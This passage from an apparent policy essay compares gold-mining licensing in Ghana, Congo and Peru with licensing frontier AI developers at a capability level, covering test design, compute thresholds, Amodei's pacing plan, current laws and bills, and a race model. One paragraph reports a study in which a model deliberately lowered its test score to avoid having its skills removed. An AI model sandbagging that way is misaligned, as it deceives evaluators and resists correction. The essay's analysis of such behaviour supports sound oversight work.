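Ankomah and Donyina suggest that a government could instead stop issuing new licences and refuse to renew those that expire. How quickly this works depends on how long licences last. If expiry dates are spread evenly, a freeze on renewals would end half of one-year licences within six months, but only a tenth of five-year licences. Short licences make it easier to tighten the rules later, but miners who hold them have less reason to invest in cleaner equipment or restore the land, since they may not be there to benefit.

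### Why some permits changed behaviour

Independent review alone can't explain why Congo's reform worked better than Ghana's licence. Ghana's EPA is already separate from its Minerals Commission, much as Congo's environment ministry is separate from its mining registry. But the EPA has too few staff to monitor permit holders, and most miners never apply for a permit. Congo's reviewers dealt with operators who had already paid for a permit and could lose it.

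A working scheme therefore has to make legal mining worth more to miners than illegal mining. Ghana could do this by offering land and faster licensing decisions, while closing unlicensed pits and refusing their gold. Peru made legal status easy to obtain but let miners keep it without meeting the conditions, so they had little reason to spend money on compliance. Enforcing a deadline would have given them a reason, but the government would then have had to shut down tens of thousands of miners.

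## Licensing AI developers to hold them at a capability level

A government that licensed frontier AI developers would have far fewer applicants than Ghana, which has over a million small-scale miners to license. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs. They would be easy to find because they have offices, bank accounts and a great deal of revenue to lose, but deciding what the licence should allow would be much harder.

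A licence that holds a developer at a capability level forbids the developer to build or use a model above that level. The regulator needs a definition of the level, tests that show how close a model is to it, the power to refuse permission, and a sanction for developers who go ahead anyway.

### Defining the level and testing for it

A capability limit has to name the tasks, the score, and the conditions of the test, because a rule against "AI as good as a human expert" would be too vague to enforce. The conditions include which tools and how much computing power the model may use. For example, a licence might forbid any model that can complete, without help, half of a secret set of AI research tasks that would each take a skilled person a week.

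Luck affects the score less when the test has more tasks. A model that would succeed at 55% of such tasks in the long run is over the limit, but it would have about a 13% chance of scoring below 50% on a test of 100 tasks. With 400 tasks, the chance falls to about 2%.

A developer also has to stop before the model reaches the limit, because the model keeps improving between tests. Let *C* be the highest permitted score, *g* the points a model gains each week of training, *w* the weeks between tests, and *e* the points by which a test may understate the model's ability. Training then has to stop when the measured score reaches

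*C* − *gw* − *e*.

If the limit is 50 points, a model gains 2 points a week, and tests are held every three weeks and may understate its capability by 8 points, the developer has to stop at 36. Weekly tests would raise the stopping point to 40, which would give developers a reason to welcome frequent testing.

A regulator can't test a model before it is trained, so it has to predict the model's capabilities from the developer's planned compute, data and methods, and from the scores of earlier models. These predictions are still imprecise, and a permit to start training should therefore require tests as training proceeds.

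### Compute thresholds and capability tests

A compute threshold avoids much of this trouble because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it, and inspectors can check that figure against the number of chips. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, whereas a capability limit still applies however little compute a developer needs to reach it.

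Scher and Thiergart would ideally want international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. They use compute thresholds instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a good safety case would contain.

A regulator can combine the two kinds of limit, using compute to decide which developers must be tested and the test results to decide whether they may continue. It would still have to lower the compute threshold over time, or a developer with better methods could reach the forbidden capability level without being tested.

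Tests are also harder to trust than a count of chips. Scher and Thiergart write that a country testing another's model has to know that it has the right model, that neither side can steal the other's secrets, and that the test measures what it should. Nvidia's newer chips have a secure mode that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Inspectors could use it to check that the tested model is the one the developer uses. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government, and the secure mode doesn't improve a bad test.

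A company that wants permission to continue would also prefer a low score, and some models produce one without being told to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document saying that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its score fell from 99% to 34%. That model is now very old, and newer ones are better at recognising tests.

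Evaluators can reduce this problem by briefly training the model on similar tasks, which often brings out abilities it didn't show at first. They can also compare its test scores with its everyday work. A model that fails a coding test but writes most of the company's code warrants further testing. To make this comparison, evaluators need to be inside the company, where they can see how staff use the model.

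### From the 2023 proposals to Amodei's plan

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting for developers, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Of these measures, governments mostly adopted the reporting requirements.

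By June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gives the most detailed version, with five principles for legislation. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, explains how they would work. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, not just before selling it. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run as well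 as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with about the same access as employees, much as bank examiners do.

Another principle is a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. The last principle concerns the pace of development. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the compute used for research or blocking models that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers that a qualified agency run the second method, because it rewards companies for making models safer. A compute limit stops a company at the same point however good its safeguards are.

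Parekh calls the combination of testing, blocking and thresholds close to a licence to train. But it wouldn't hold developers at one capability level permanently, because they could pass each threshold once they had the right safeguards. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

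The proposal that OpenAI's leaders made the same day includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement, as Parekh points out.

### How much a waiting period slows research

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

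Even a 14-day wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Progress lost in a 14-day wait, days | Progress lost in a 90-day wait, days |
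|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 | 18 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 45 |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 | 81 |

The wait therefore delays progress only a little now, but would delay it much more if models began to improve research very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. If several models contributed to that gain, each one accounted for only part of it, and a 14-day wait would probably delay progress by well under a week.

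The wait also limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next one. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 such steps a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. If self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic, 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks in total, and 90-day waits would add almost 18 months.

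Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. In the meantime, its staff have found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. The delay is a larger concession than the 14 days, but the company can cancel it at any time.

### What the law requires now

The laws already in force, or about to take effect, mostly require developers to disclose things.

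| Law | Main duties | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and audit |
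| European Union, AI Act | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Safety duties, with power to restrict or recall a model |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register certain public services | Approval before public release |

California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but its main duties apply only to those with revenues above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its own safety framework, but a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

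The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The European Commission can fine the developer of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order the model withdrawn from the EU market. But it can't stop an American company from training the model in Texas and using it there.

None of the five laws requires a permit to train an AI model. China's rules come closest to a licence, because companies need official clearance before they offer certain AI services to the public. But the assessment for that clearance is largely about political content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

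The US government has relied on companies' cooperation. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

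### Three bills in Congress

Congress has several stronger proposals. A bill from July would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), but it would not specify when they must do so.

Hashim and colleagues compare three broader bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and would set no binding federal safety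 standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how much the developer puts into building them. These limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

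Of the three, only SAFE seems able to hold a developer at a capability level. A rule on releases, like MONITOR's, wouldn't stop a company from building a stronger model and using it in-house for research. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

The original FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum. Having several regulators would make it harder for a company to escape scrutiny by winning over one of them, as with the second reviewer of mining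 permits in Congo.

### One developer under a ban and under a licence

Suppose a company has a model that scores 40 on the invented test described earlier, and the highest permitted score is 50. The company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about four months at half their peak speed. It expects the new model to score 60.

| Question | Ban on large training runs | Licence with a limit of 50 |
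|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the plan? | The staff, and inspectors if they notice the run | The regulator, from the application, and evaluators in the company |
| Who can stop it? | The government, by cutting off the chips | The regulator, by refusing or halting the run |
| What does the company gain by complying? | It keeps selling its existing model | The same, and it may train up to the limit |
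| What can an unlicensed developer do? | Train in secret on hidden chips | The same, or steal a stronger model from a licensed company |
| What can a foreign developer do? | Carry on, unless its own government has joined | The same |

Inspectors have an easier job under the ban than under a licence, because a large training run is illegal from its first day and they only have to show that it is taking place. Under a licence, the same data centre may train legally, so inspectors have to find out how capable the model is becoming. Permits for gold mining caused a similar problem in Brazil.

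The licence may deter the company better than a ban would. Suppose a secret model would be worth $50 billion to the company if it went undetected. If the only penalty for breaking the ban is a $10 billion fine, the chance of detection has to exceed 83% to deter the company. If the company would instead lose a licence worth $200 billion, the chance only has to exceed 20%, and evaluators who work in the building should catch a larger share of violations than that. Legislators could attach the same penalty to a ban, for example by forbidding violators to sell their existing models. In either case, a government whose army and hospitals used those models might hesitate to impose the penalty.

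A ban gives the government more time than licensing does if deterrence fails. A licensed company that had to halt a training run 90% of the way through could finish it in about 12 days. Someone starting the same run from scratch with 5,000 hidden H100s would need more than six years, though better methods would shorten that. Licensing also keeps the company's chips and research team together, and it leaves stronger models for a thief or a hostile government to steal.

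The licence therefore suits a government that trusts its inspectors to notice a violation within days and can switch off the chips as quickly. A government without such inspectors would be safer with a ban, though it would learn less about what its developers could do.

### Would licences favour the leading companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. The charge is that established companies want rules newcomers can't afford. Karpf (2026) does not favor deregulation, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he also notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow down, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

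Compliance costs favour large companies. If testing cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with less than a day's revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would have to spend half of them. California therefore exempts smaller developers from its main duties. The exemption is harmless while only rich companies can reach the frontier, but it becomes a loophole if better methods let a small company reach it. The government could instead test every developer above a low compute threshold and pay for the tests itself.

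A limit on capability would have the opposite effect, because the leading company would reach it first and then have to wait while its competitors caught up. Under Amodei's plan, strict thresholds would reduce Anthropic's lead, while lenient ones would mostly burden its smaller rivals.

Karpf's question also applies to the auditors. The White House now wants companies to hire their own auditors, which would let them choose lenient ones. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent testing organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier labs to cover.

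### Would a regulator ever refuse?

Häggström objects that Amodei's plan would let companies keep building systems that they shouldn't build at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". If both are right, a licence based on those practices would give official approval to a dangerous activity.

A licence can be as strict as a ban if the regulator keeps refusing, but refusing becomes harder over time. A regulator that has approved ten models will be under great pressure to approve the eleventh, especially if the company has already spent billions of dollars on it. Peru's government repeatedly gave way to its registered gold miners, who had much less money for lobbying than AI companies have. A refusal before training starts would cost the company less, so a regulator is more likely to refuse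 at that stage.

The effect of licensing also depends on what happens if the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release but couldn't block any. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed regulator would approve models by default. If developers had to wait for a decision, understaffing would delay their releases instead, and they would ask Congress to hire more inspectors.

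Ghana's slow licensing process drove miners to work illegally. A frontier developer would find it much harder to operate without a licence, at least in its own country.

Lawsuits provide another check if a regulator approves too much. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule, and SAFE would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Liability would give companies a reason to do more than the licence requires. But it would work less well for the largest risks, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, just as some miners can't pay their fines.

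### When a rival abroad keeps racing

Domestic licensing is easier to achieve than a treaty. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. But a country that restrains only its own developers may increase the danger if a rival catches up in the meantime.

Gan tests this with the two countries from the model of an agreement, a leader and a follower six months behind, but now they have no agreement and the follower develops AI as fast as it can. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly chance of catastrophe rises with the capability of the models and the speed of development, and falls as safety research accumulates.

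One rule Gan tests is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows the leader just enough to keep its current danger below a limit. Another requires researchers to use a model from a fixed number of months earlier, similar to Amodei's waiting period. If the leader had no competitors, the ceiling would cut its chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and using older models would cut it to 68%. With the follower racing, the ceiling instead raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and using older models raises it to 87%.

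Both rules slow the leader late, when models are already very capable and the monthly danger is high. This gives the follower time to close in, so two countries have dangerous systems instead of one. The follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points in an open race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 with the older models.

The table compares these rules with others. The middle column applies if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, and the last column applies if both continue to the end.

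| Rule for the leader | Global chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both continue |
|---|---|---|
| None, full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 25% for safety, 5% for capability research, the rest for customers | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
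| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |

The finding that the first two rules backfire depends on the middle column's assumption that the winner of the race stops the loser. It is far from clear that the winner could or would do so. If both countries continue to the end, the ceiling makes no visible difference and the older models help slightly. The starting risk of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

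Gan's lag is also longer than Anthropic's 14 days, and a 14-day lag would probably have a much smaller effect in either direction. A capability limit could act more like the risk ceiling, because it allows full speed until the model is nearly dangerous and then slows the leader sharply.

Rules that slow the leader from the start or use the delay for safety research give the best results. The 12-month pause lowers the risk most in the middle column, but it uses up the whole lead. If all the computing power goes to customers, the pause also loses most of its benefit, and the follower then overtakes the leader.

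The leader can gain time by making itself harder to copy. If it halves the rate at which its methods reach the follower, the follower needs 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up with a halted leader. The leader can then pause for longer, and the global risk falls from 29% to 18%. Amodei's wider plan takes a similar approach, maintaining export controls on chips while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China.

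In Gan's model, a government that has to act alone does best with a licence that reserves a quarter of each developer's computing power for safety research and sharply limits capability research from the first day. Even with this licence, the model's estimated chance of catastrophe is 41%, which is a strong reason to keep negotiating with the follower.
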